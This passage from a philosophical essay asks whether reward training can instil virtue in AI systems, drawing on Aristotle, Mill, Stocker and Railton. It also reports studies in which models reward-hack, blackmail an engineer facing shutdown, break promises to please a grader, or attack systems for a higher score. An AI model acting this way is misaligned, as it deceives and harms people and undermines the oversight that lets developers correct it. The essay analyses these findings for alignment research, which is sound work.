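If she leaves training on and reverses the points, a similar number of answers will return the program to an even chance of lying. Aristotle would have expected something like this, since he says the same causes produce and destroy a virtue. But he also wants a finished character to be firm and unchangeable, and this program's honesty is firm only until someone retrains it.

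In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward builds habits of thought into an agent, so we shouldn't expect the agent to care mainly about reward. He also denied that a reward function is a statement of how good different outcomes are. The forum essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees with him and makes the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods won't necessarily act to maximise its reward function. That claim is enough for the reply from habituation, because the critics infer the agent's motive from its training, and the update rule shows that this inference is invalid.

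The argument is weaker for Q-learning agents like those of Tennant and colleagues, which choose each move by its estimated reward, than for policy-gradient systems. Many policy-gradient systems also train a second network to predict reward, to make the updates more stable, but the finished policy can act without it.

### Selected for one thing, aiming at another

Training by reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Critics sometimes argue that it eventually must, because training keeps whatever earns reward. By the same argument, evolution would have produced animals that pursue genetic fitness, and it didn't. If it had made us care about fitness, men would compete to donate sperm. Our ancestors' taste for sugar helped them survive because ripe fruit was a good source of energy. People now satisfy that taste with diet cola, which does nothing for their fitness. Many also use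 contraception, though they want sex as much as their ancestors did.

Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes with it. If the dealer's program earns a point exactly when it reports the service record correctly, training favours a program that aims at correct reports as strongly as one that aims at points. Natural selection similarly favoured parental affection for its effects on descendants, with good results. But it also gave people a taste for sugar, which still leads them to sweet things now that these often do harm. The evolutionary comparison therefore supports the claim that a trained agent may aim at something other than reward, but it gives us little reason to expect that this will be a virtue.

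The comparison with evolution is also weaker than it looks. Evolution works on genes over many generations, while a training procedure can adjust one program millions of times using the reward that the critics worry about. Our remote ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have wanted it, whereas a program trained on text can have a concept of reward before anyone starts rewarding it.

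Reward-seeking could take over in a more detailed version of the dealer's program, which has two ways of arriving at an answer. It can read the service record and report what it finds, or it can predict which answer the scorer will mark as true and give that one. As long as both methods earn a point every time, reward strengthens whichever one the program has just used and favours neither on average. Which method takes over then depends on luck or on which one the program was more likely to use before training.

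Suppose the scorer is wrong about one car in a hundred. A program that reports the record loses a point on that car, so it averages 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 points per answer. A program that predicts the scorer's verdict gives the false answer that the scorer marks as correct, so it averages 1. The difference is small but consistent, so a long enough training run favours the program that aims at the score. The two programs would agree about the other ninety-nine cars, so the dealer might never notice the difference.

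This second program is rather like Mill's miser. It tells the truth only because the truth usually scores well, so it would exactly fit the critics' description of a collapse of motive. The reply from habituation shows that reward-based training doesn't have to produce such an agent, but the critics can answer that it sometimes will.

Some critics go further and appeal to a proof that certain learning methods, including Q-learning, eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. They conclude that if tampering with the scoring would earn more than honest work, the agent must eventually learn to tamper. But the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A person who tried every drug would probably end up addicted to something, and most people avoid this by not trying them. Any real program leaves most of its possible actions untried, and training can't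 strengthen behaviour that never occurs. This is less reassuring if the program can work out, without trying it, that tampering would earn more reward.

### A robot that gives up stealing

A few machine ethicists have tried to design this kind of moral education for a machine. *The Anatomy of moral agency* (Crook and Corneli, 2021) describes a design called VirtuosA, for "virtuous algorithm". It is based on the work of the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard, who divided the self into parts such as thought, feeling, will and soul. In Willard's account the soul absorbs a person's repeated choices, and VirtuosA represents it partly as a store of habits and partly as a set of weights that determine which component prevails.

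They illustrate it with a building site on a nine-by-nine grid. A novice robot collects supplies from one square and earns a reward for delivering them to another. A mentor robot, which a human may be controlling remotely, shows the novice how. The novice gets small rewards for being near the mentor and larger ones from the tasks it learns there, so it forms the habit of following and copying the mentor.

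The mentor then leaves, and the novice starts to experiment. When a second robot arrives with supplies, the novice discovers that it can ram the newcomer, take its load and deliver it. This is quicker than going to the collection point, and it disables the other robot, which then can't compete for the next load. Each successful robbery earns reward, so robbery becomes a habit.

When the mentor returns, the novice follows it again and watches it repair the injured robot and give it fresh supplies. The more often the novice sees this, the more reward it attaches to the result, and it begins to plan the same acts for itself. At first the old habit still dominates. With enough repetition and a strong enough "executive centre" (the part that represents the will), the novice comes to repair the other robot instead of robbing it. Crook and Corneli assume that the new habit will carry over to other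 situations.

The story does illustrate part of the reply, which is that a disposition that began in greed can be cured by repeated action in the company of a good example, much as Aristotle recommends. Crook and Corneli also make the good point that character affects what a person considers in the first place. Few people who go into a bank for cash consider robbing it. Such a habit is partly self-sustaining, because the agent hardly ever tries the alternative that might have brought more reward.

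The novice in VirtuosA still learns through reward, however. It follows the mentor because being near the mentor is rewarding, and it learns kindness because watching the mentor raises the reward it attaches to kind acts. The same steps would have produced a better robber if the mentor had been better at robbery. The executive centre acts on values that come from outside the robot, so a critic would locate the ethics in whoever chose those values and whoever drove the mentor.

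The change may not last, either, because robbery is still the faster way to deliver supplies. If the mentor leaves again and the novice goes back to experimenting, it will return to robbery unless the reward it now attaches to kindness outweighs the time robbery saves. Crook and Corneli describe the example only as a high-level design on paper, so it illustrates how such a robot might learn but gives no evidence of how often it would.

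### Habit without reasons

The novice could repair other robots reliably for years without any idea of why it should. The philosopher Julia Annas would say it had picked up a routine. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she compares virtue in *Intelligent Virtue* to a practical skill such as tennis or playing the piano. Both involve "the need to learn" and "the drive to aspire". The learner has to grasp the reasons behind what her teacher does, or she won't know what to do in situations the teacher never covered. She also has to want to get better. A practised player no longer deliberates about each stroke, and a generous person needn't deliberate about each gift, but either could explain her decision afterwards.

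In a passage that MacIver (2021) quotes on his blog, Annas says that people pass on virtue by giving and receiving reasons, and she contrasts the learner's improvement with "predictable repetition". Her earlier article *Virtue as a Skill* finds the same demand for reasons in ancient ethics. The ancient philosophers were interested in the intellectual structure of skill. A skilled person grasps the principles of her field and can reflect on whether a particular action is justified.

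Some version of this demand seems right, though the demand as stated may be too strong. Many fine tennis players are hopeless at explaining how they play, and many kind people would struggle to say what their kindness consists in. But training by reward has trouble meeting even a weak version. When the girl's father tells her that her brother has no crayons of his own, he gives her a reason that she can also apply to lunches and umbrellas. A reward of −1 shows that an answer scored badly but not what was wrong with it, so in Burnyeat's terms reward can supply something like "the that" but not "the because".

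The dealer's program might therefore have learned to tell customers the truth, or only to repeat the service record. Both habits would have earned the same points. But if a mechanic mentioned that somebody had entered the wrong mileage in the record, a program that understood why customers need the truth would tell them about the error, while one that had learned only to repeat the record would not.

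Honesty trained in one type of situation may not spread far to others. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, cites a very large study of moral education that tested children in grades 5 to 8 and found very little correlation between honesty in one type of situation and honesty in another. A child who wouldn't steal might still cheat on a test. Adams thinks this is partly because lying, stealing and cheating are bad for different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions and motives to avoid each. If he is right, a program rewarded for honesty about gearboxes may be no more truthful than before about its own mistakes.

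Adams turns the same evidence against Annas. If honesty isn't a single psychological trait, perhaps learners don't need to think about honesty at all, and would do better to understand what is wrong with each kind of act. He recalls that his parents discussed ethics constantly but hardly mentioned the virtues, talking instead about what people owe each other and about good and bad motives. He accepts Annas's claim that a virtue, unlike a routine, is a habituated ability continually informed by thought, but objects that she says too little about how people come to want to be brave or just. Burnyeat and Mill do offer answers, but both rely on pleasure, which the dealer's program may not be able to feel.

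Berberich and Diepold were more optimistic. They concluded that a virtuous machine looks possible if we equate performing a task well with acting virtuously. Most of the difficulty lies in that assumption, because a pickpocket who returns a wallet only because a policeman is watching also performs the task, but without virtue. They suggest richer sources of reward than a scorer. Other people's disapproval could count as a negative reward, and so could the machine's own criticism of what it did. A machine that criticised itself would have something like the regret that some readers find in Aristotle. It would still need a standard to judge itself by, and if that standard were only its expected score, self-criticism would be more of the same training.

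Aristotle counts feeling as part of virtue, and feeling is harder to supply. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, cites the view of Constantinescu and Crisp that robots can't literally be virtuous because they lack right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. Zare thinks a machine could have a character in principle, but it would need a body, or something like one, to regulate, so that things could go well or badly for it. Its emotional episodes would also have to add up to a history, and it would need a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values.

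The dealer's program meets none of Zare's conditions. Training has changed it, but it retains only the number 5 from those 160 answers. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, since it isn't obvious that an honest agent must have something like a body. They also only address whether an agent has a character, and Zare points out that an agent could meet all of them and still organise itself around indefensible ends.

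A designer could try to supply the missing reasons by having the program explain its answers and rewarding good explanations. This might work, and is closer to how parents teach. But the program could also learn to produce explanations that score well, just as it learned to produce answers that do. To find out whether it acts on the reasons it gives, someone would have to change the facts those reasons mention and see whether its answers change. For example, if it says it reports faults because buyers rely on the record, it should speak up when a buyer is relying on a record it knows is wrong.

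## What language models learn when character is trained

Unlike the dealer's program, which has one adjustable number and no earlier training, a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing. It can therefore write like a saint or like a murderous computer from science fiction before anyone tries to teach it morals. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI then try to train it to keep to one character, that of an honest and considerate assistant. Experiments on these models give some evidence about how far reward determines the resulting character and whether the finished model is trying to get the reward.

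### From a written description to a score

Character training usually starts with a written description of good conduct. Anthropic's is called a constitution and sets out how its model Claude should act and why. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Neither company discloses its full method, as Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training*, but the main techniques are public.

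In one of them, the model answers a request, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the answer against the description. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the kinds of answer that score well. The score usually depends on the conversation alone. If a customer asks about a gearbox, the judge considers whether the answer was truthful and tactful, but doesn't learn how the car runs afterward. Such a reward is like the one that gave 0.8 for a true answer about the kitchen doors, whether or not the visitor ate. Even if the description told the judge to prefer whichever answer will do the most good, the score would depend on the judge's prediction rather than on what happened.

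Developers reward models for outcomes too, mostly when they train skills. For example, a model may earn a reward when the software it writes passes automatic tests. Much of the cheating that worries researchers starts in this kind of training.

Other techniques need no score. A developer can collect conversations in which an assistant behaves well, or documents that describe such an assistant, and train the model to predict their words. If *a*\* is the text that follows a situation *s*, the update is

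$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid s)
$$

Training a model to imitate text uses the policy-gradient update with the reward fixed at 1 and the answer taken from the text instead of the model's own attempts. Nothing in the formula measures an outcome. A critic could call this a reward for imitation, but by that standard a child who learns a poem by heart is also maximising a reward. Researchers call the method *supervised fine-tuning* when the texts are conversations and *synthetic document fine-tuning* when they are documents another model wrote for the purpose.

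### The same cheating under different instructions

A model engages in *reward hacking* when it earns reward by a trick its designers didn't intend. A model asked to repair software, for example, might mark the difficult tests to be skipped so that the rest pass. Reward hacking can also make a model behave worse in ways that nobody rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to two studies from 2025, one of them by MacDiarmid and colleagues. It also credits MacDiarmid's team, among others, with a partial remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training present the cheating as acceptable.

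*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's scores for misaligned behaviour clearly rose when it began to cheat during training, and didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models that cheated under instructions presenting the cheating as aligned behaviour scored about as well as models that had never cheated.

So rewarding the same sort of cheating led to wider misconduct in one case but not in the other. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs all evening needn't become a liar at home, because bluffing is part of the game, but someone who starts marking cards may well end up with lower standards in general.

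A critic can reply, correctly in formal terms, that a reward function covers states as well as actions and that the instructions are part of the state, so cheating with permission is a different behaviour from cheating without it. But the reward was the same with or without permission, so anyone who looked only at the scoring rule, as the critics advise, would have predicted the same character in both cases.

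The study also tried to inoculate a model by changing its beliefs. Before the model learned to cheat, the researchers trained it on documents implying that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour. Judging by its answers, the model came to believe this. It affirmed the claim significantly more often than the original model did, even under hostile prompts and in debate, and it judged its own cheating less harshly. But learning to cheat still led to wider misconduct. A model can evidently state and defend an opinion about its conduct that has little influence on how its character develops, so asking a model about its motives may be a poor way to discover them.

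### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns from emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's rewards probably did not cause its tendency to blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats. When the model had to act on its own with email and other tools, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from its pretraining text, treating the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI does in such stories. It misbehaved more often when the experimenters gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the tendency to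 blackmail is a counterexample to a strict collapse of selection, because the model had it without ever being rewarded for it.

As a first remedy, the team had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. This reduced the model's average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

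Next, the team generated new answers under an extra instruction to be open, to respect society's rules and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training the model on the answers. The assistant in these conversations resisted temptation as it had before, but it discussed its ethics and values more often while doing so. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the team used nearly three times as much data.

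In a third set of examples, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round someone's oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice without being tempted itself. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas. Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

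Training on the advice also helped on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not. Most of these comparisons used imitation because it is quicker, but Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, has similar effects.

These results recall Burnyeat's distinction between knowing that an act is right and knowing why. The plain refusals showed the model what to do, and the better examples also included the reason. So a designer can evidently supply the reasons that a reward leaves out.

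It is less clear that the model acts on the reasons it learned to give. In one sample of its reasoning about Kyle, the retrained model writes that blackmail would be manipulative and that integrity matters. It also writes, "I need to demonstrate that I'll accept legitimate oversight decisions." An agent might write that because it respects oversight or because it suspects it is being watched.

In one of the team's odder results, training on well-behaved answers reduced later misconduct more when the answers came after an instruction to stop at nothing. As with inoculation prompting, what the model learned from an example depended on the instructions around it.

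Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about its constitution. Some describe Claude's character directly, and others are stories in which an AI follows the constitution and the narrator explains its thinking. About 12,000 of the stories portray what the team considers good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in a difficult conversation. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, training on a large collection of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% without any reward. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) examines how teaching a model its specification first affects what it learns from later alignment training.

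A model could memorise a constitution without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models which remembered the constitution best also tended to do best on the blackmail test. But they also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. We would suspect that a person had learned about honesty without becoming honest if he could always say what an honest person would think but gave a different answer when asked for his own opinion.

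### Whether a lesson about one vice spreads

Adams's evidence about schoolchildren suggested that honesty in one kind of situation is a poor predictor of honesty in another, but training a language model on one kind of wrongdoing can have surprisingly wide effects. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral 7B, a small model, and trained it only to be helpful. More than 90% of its answers to a standard set of harmful requests were then unsafe, and when a user asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, it listed dozens.

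The team wrote four constitutions: one consequentialist, one deontological, one drawing on virtue ethics, and one describing an agent that exists to serve human beings. For each constitution, a larger model criticised the helpful model's bad answers and rewrote them. Under the consequentialist constitution, it criticised the advice about the co-worker on the grounds that such a campaign would cause distress and reduce productivity. The team then trained copies of the helpful model to imitate 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten ones, without using any reward.

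The rewritten answers were all about harassment for some copies and all about illegal acts for others. These copies became safer on every kind of request, including kinds the team had removed from their training. Even the least safe copy gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original helpful model.

The models also learned some of the moral theory behind the refusals. Del Pinal and colleagues showed them 360 statements of ethical belief and asked whether they would say such things. Models trained on a consequentialist's refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements than the helpful model had, and less with deontological ones. Models trained on deontological refusals showed the opposite pattern. The two theories mostly lead to the same response to a request for help with harassment, so the models must have learned the difference largely from the reasons given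 in the refusals.

Agreeing with a statement about duty is very different from acting on it. The test also worked poorly for two of the constitutions. The helpful model already agreed with most of the statements about virtue, so training could change little. The broadly trained model meant to serve human beings hedged so much that its answers were hard to classify.

The experiment still creates a difficulty for the critics. If one training procedure can produce both a consequentialist outlook and a deontological one, the procedure isn't what makes an outlook consequentialist. This experiment used imitation, and the critics object to reward, but *MoralReason* had already used reinforcement learning to produce both a utilitarian reasoner and a deontological one.

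Whether the collapse of justification occurs is a separate question. Del Pinal and colleagues want developers to choose between ethical theories partly by comparing how safe the trained models are on familiar and unfamiliar requests. The virtue constitution produced the safest model when training covered all kinds of harmful request, but the consequentialist constitution did when training covered only harassment. A company that adopts the virtue constitution because it leads to the fewest harmful answers is in Tom's position, however little its model reasons about consequences. Another company might adopt it for Ines's reason and end up with an identical model, so experiments on the models couldn't show which company was right about why honesty is a virtue.

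Character training works on bad characters as well. Maiya and colleagues gave three small models eleven characters each, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that hides malice behind helpful-looking advice. They described each character in about ten first-person sentences. A larger model answered in character, and the team trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team trained it on those too.

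To see what had changed, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had another model guess from the answer which trait it had chosen. They repeated this thousands of times to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. So models from three different companies had moved towards much the same character, and the team's description of that character influenced the result more than each model's starting character did.

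The characters were also fairly firm. When the researchers told models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves, models given a character only through instructions often went back to being a standard helpful assistant. The trained models were more likely to stay in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A program that tried to recognise the character from the second reply scored 0.95 out of 1 for one of the models, compared with 0.79 for a version that hadn't trained on its own reflections. Firmness is one of Aristotle's conditions for virtue, but a vice can also be firm. Both scores are averages over all eleven characters, so the saboteur's malice was presumably fairly firm too.

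Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used reinforcement learning, which neither of these studies did. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, they tried to reproduce an OpenAI study that had rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness. In each of 100 rounds, their model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 answers in all. It improved on subjects outside its training and on general tests of alignment, and it was harder to lure into a bad character. This is fairly direct evidence that reward can train something as broad as a trait.

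The same training had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for these models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. The second suggestion makes sense because their training method compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. If all sixteen answers score nine out of ten, none is better than average, so the reward doesn't change the model.

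Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This can be reconciled with the other results. Kutasov and colleagues, at the same company, also found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests did little to improve behaviour in other situations. Del Pinal's model started in such a bad state that almost any training in decent behaviour could have had wide effects. Claude has already had extensive training, and people use it in far more kinds of situation than any set of tests includes. So developers can sometimes get a good trait to carry over to new situations, but they can't yet rely on it.

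### Models that aim at the grade

Researchers need something like the test with the rat and the moved water to tell whether a model cares about honesty or only about its score. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, run such a test by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work.

Two copies of the model are trained on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, these are swapped. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, never how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

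Models tend to suspect a test when told in their instructions what the grader wants, though this would be simpler than using documents. One model chose to follow the users' preference instead of the grader's because it expected graders to reward that. The documents also have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If a model learned only that the grader liked a certain style of code, it might infer that users liked it too and adopt the style for their sake.

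Let *f* be some behaviour, such as breaking a promise in order to finish a task. The researchers compare how often the two copies do it:

$$
\text{gap} = \text{rate}(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}(G_{\neg f}, D_f)
$$

The first rate is for the copy that believes the grader *G* rewards *f* and the developer *D* wants the opposite. The second is for the copy that believes *D* wants *f* and *G* rewards the opposite. A model unaffected by these beliefs would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer's preference over the grader's would have a negative gap.

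To check the method, the team first trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to complete the task.

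| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the earlier version believed that the grader rewarded completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled. The same belief multiplied the later version's odds by about 68.

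The later copy that believed in an honest grader kept its promise 91% of the time, and anyone who saw only that copy might have called it trustworthy. But it resembles a person who deals honestly because doing so is to their advantage. This result comes close to directly measuring a collapse of motive, which became more severe as training went on. The reply from habituation depends on motives moving away from reward, but o3's moved towards it under this training.

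The finding is limited because these versions had none of the safety training that developers normally give a model before releasing it. Both sets of documents reduced how often the earlier version broke promises, probably because so much discussion of honesty made the concept more salient. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

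The same trend appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. Training one open model to cheat also raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 points to 86.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, distinguishes cheating from seeking reward. A model may seek reward without ever cheating. It may also skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without any thought of reward. That would be a bad trait, but it wouldn't mean that the model's motives had been reduced to seeking reward.

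Models from several developers also reason about grading without prompting. When a user asked for a random odd number, one version of o3 picked up on a stray line about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in about 30% of cases and acted to score well in about 40%.

Some of this reasoning never appears in writing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that the model was aware of grading, though neither it nor the prompt had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward. Lindsey warns that such reasoning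 is becoming harder to detect from outside, because recent models write down less of their reasoning.

Internal states other than thoughts about the grader also affect a model's conduct. Zare describes experiments in which researchers altered representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed how often it cheated, flattered and blackmailed. These experiments don't show that the model feels anything.

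Qi, Wright and colleagues, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a large Claude model in 80 settings where it could earn reward by cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, the model would do serious harm to get a high score, including attacking computer systems without permission. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The version they started from never made such attacks.

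The new model behaved badly when it thought it was being scored, but it appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader, or no reward to gain by misbehaving. The team found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task in front of it, and they say that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly have revealed a problem. Its good behaviour may have come from traits that survived the training, or from having nothing to gain by behaving badly. We can't tell which from tests that gave it no incentive to misbehave.

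## Valuing a virtue for its own sake

Suppose a program told the truth even when researchers gave it something to gain by lying. A defender of trained virtue could then say that the program values honesty for its own sake, and that what first made it honest no longer matters. Mill thought people come to love virtue for itself after first wanting it for what it brings them. If a program can do the same, its motive hasn't been reduced to seeking reward.

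The defender might also make the much bolder claim that whatever is valuable in itself can't be a mere means, so the justification of honesty hasn't become consequentialist either. But a miser values money for its own sake, and that doesn't make money valuable in itself. Similarly, a program's motives can't show why honesty is good.

### A visitor who comes out of duty

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) asks us to imagine a long stay in hospital. You are bored and restless when Smith crosses the whole town to see you again. You thank him warmly, and he replies that he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty, but as he talks, it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, rather than because you are friends.

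Smith has done something good for a reason he sincerely believes in, yet most patients would be disappointed. Stocker thinks a good life needs harmony between what we value and what moves us, and that modern ethical theories rule this out. A utilitarian can value friendship for the pleasure it brings. But if she sees her friend in order to produce pleasure, anyone else who produced as much would do equally well. So to have real friends, she must keep her theory out of her motives. Stocker thinks adding goods such as love to the theory doesn't help, because someone who aims at love in general can still overlook the person she is with.

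A program that told a customer about a faulty gearbox only for the sake of honesty would be a little like Smith. It wouldn't be trying to earn points, but it wouldn't be thinking of the customer's safety either. This matters less for honesty than for kindness. A customer wants the truth and rarely minds whether the salesman is fond of her, but kindness without interest in its recipient is hardly kindness. So valuing a virtue for its own sake should not mean caring about the virtue instead of the people it concerns.

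### A husband who would change if he had to

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, answers on behalf of consequentialists by comparing two devoted husbands. John explains that people should help each other when they are in a good position to, and that he knows his wife's needs better than anyone, an explanation that might well hurt her. Juan at first says only that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan adds that the world is better with marriages like his in it, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest.

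Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. Juan wants to lead the life that does the most good, but he doesn't try to work out the best act for every choice. He ordinarily acts for Linda's sake. He would also try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible, which Railton calls a counterfactual condition on his motives. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A professional tells the player to devote himself to the play itself, and he comes to love it. He also wins more, and he would have dropped the new attitude if it hadn't helped him win.

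Railton argues that Juan can value Linda for herself even if he would give her up under some conditions, and that denying this confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. To value something for itself is to have reasons that don't derive from some other concern, and those reasons needn't always outweigh others. Otherwise nobody could value both a spouse and a child for themselves, since at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict.

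Juan's devotion is also stronger than the condition suggests. He and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, though he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam for a village well. Railton accepts that Juan acts wrongly here. But a man who would have sent the money might be less devoted and more cynical, and do less good over his life. A consequentialist can therefore approve of a character that sometimes leads a person to knowingly do wrong.

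Stocker had already considered an egoist who learns to care about others because caring brings more pleasure. He thought such a person might need a mental alarm clock to wake him from his unselfishness now and then, so that he could check whether it was bringing him more pleasure and reshape it if it wasn't. Stocker allowed that this might be possible but didn't think it sounded like a satisfying life. Railton's tennis player is better off because he hides neither his desire to win nor his love of the game from himself.

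In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the problem goes beyond motives, because relationships also differ in the conditions that govern them. Two men may treat their wives with equal warmth, but if one would leave when the marriage stopped doing enough good, he has a different kind of marriage. Utilitarians have another answer, which *The Alienation Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, calls the subsumption strategy: caring about everyone's welfare already includes direct concern for individuals. That would improve Smith's visit, though perhaps not by much, since he would care about his friend in the same way he cared about every other patient on the ward.

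### Where the condition lies in a trained program

Suppose Tom's program now tells the truth simply because anything else would be a lie. Tom checks his figures every month and would retrain the program if its honesty began to lose him satisfied customers. This resembles Juan's marriage, in which direct concern operates within limits that depend on results. But Juan both loves Linda and would reconsider, whereas at the dealership the program has the concern and Tom, who serves as Stocker's alarm clock, has the condition.

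Together, Tom and his program therefore resemble a sophisticated consequentialist. The program alone is more like a child raised by a sophisticated consequentialist to be honest. Ines would retrain her program only if it became less honest, so she and her program don't resemble Juan at all. On Cocking and Oakley's approach, this difference could matter even if the two programs were identical, because a customer's trust in Tom's program depends on what Tom would do next year.

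If training never stops, nobody needs to check figures. The program that earned reward for feeding the visitor stayed truthful only as long as telling the truth got the visitor fed. It met something like Railton's condition, but mechanically, because its probabilities would shift without its having thought anything, whereas Juan would change because he had come to think badly of his life.

We can learn little about a program's current motives from the fact that a developer could retrain it. A stroke might leave Juan indifferent to Linda, but that wouldn't show he had never loved her. We learn more from how easily a trait gives way and what makes it do so. The later version of o3 usually kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded. Juan gets on the train even though he knows about the well. A program that stops being honest when it learns of a different grader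 is unlike Juan and closer to an egoist who never gave up his old motive.

### Hurka on loving the good

Even if a program valued honesty for itself, a consequentialist theory could still explain why honesty matters. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka, 2010) describes a theory of this kind. It starts from goods that don't involve virtue, such as pleasure and knowledge, and from evils such as pain and false belief. It then counts loving a good for itself, which includes wanting, pursuing and taking pleasure in it, as a further intrinsic good. Hating an evil for itself is also an intrinsic good, while loving evils and hating goods are evils. The good attitudes are the virtues. A saleswoman who wants her customer to know the truth about the gearbox has a virtue, and her wanting it is good in itself even if the customer doesn't listen.

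Hurka's account makes it easier for a program to qualify as virtuous in two ways. First, the agent needn't think about goodness, since wanting to know something out of curiosity also counts as loving knowledge. Second, Hurka thinks virtue belongs primarily to a person's attitude at the moment, and that a virtuous trait is only a disposition to have such attitudes. If so, retraining the program tomorrow couldn't make today's attitude less virtuous. Aristotle would disagree, because he thought virtue requires a firm character. Even on Hurka's account, the program would have to want something, and rewarding 160 answers about gearboxes may not have made it want anything.

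On Hurka's account, an ideally virtuous person loves things in proportion to their value, so if one pleasure is ten times as great as another, she wants it ten times as much. He imagines someone who cares 30% more about her own good than about other people's. Offered nine units of good for herself or ten for a stranger, she takes the nine, because to her they weigh as much as 11.7. She would give up seven units for the stranger's ten, because her seven weigh only 9.1. Hurka counts her as reasonably virtuous, and she does the right thing fairly often.

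Hurka uses "the right thing" here to mean the act that produces the greatest surplus of good over evil. In his account, an act is right because of the good it causes, while an attitude is virtuous because of the good it is directed at. A person can therefore act rightly from a vicious motive, or wrongly from a virtuous one. For example, a prosecutor who convicts a dangerous man out of personal malice may act rightly, while one who prosecutes an innocent man on good evidence to protect the public acts wrongly.

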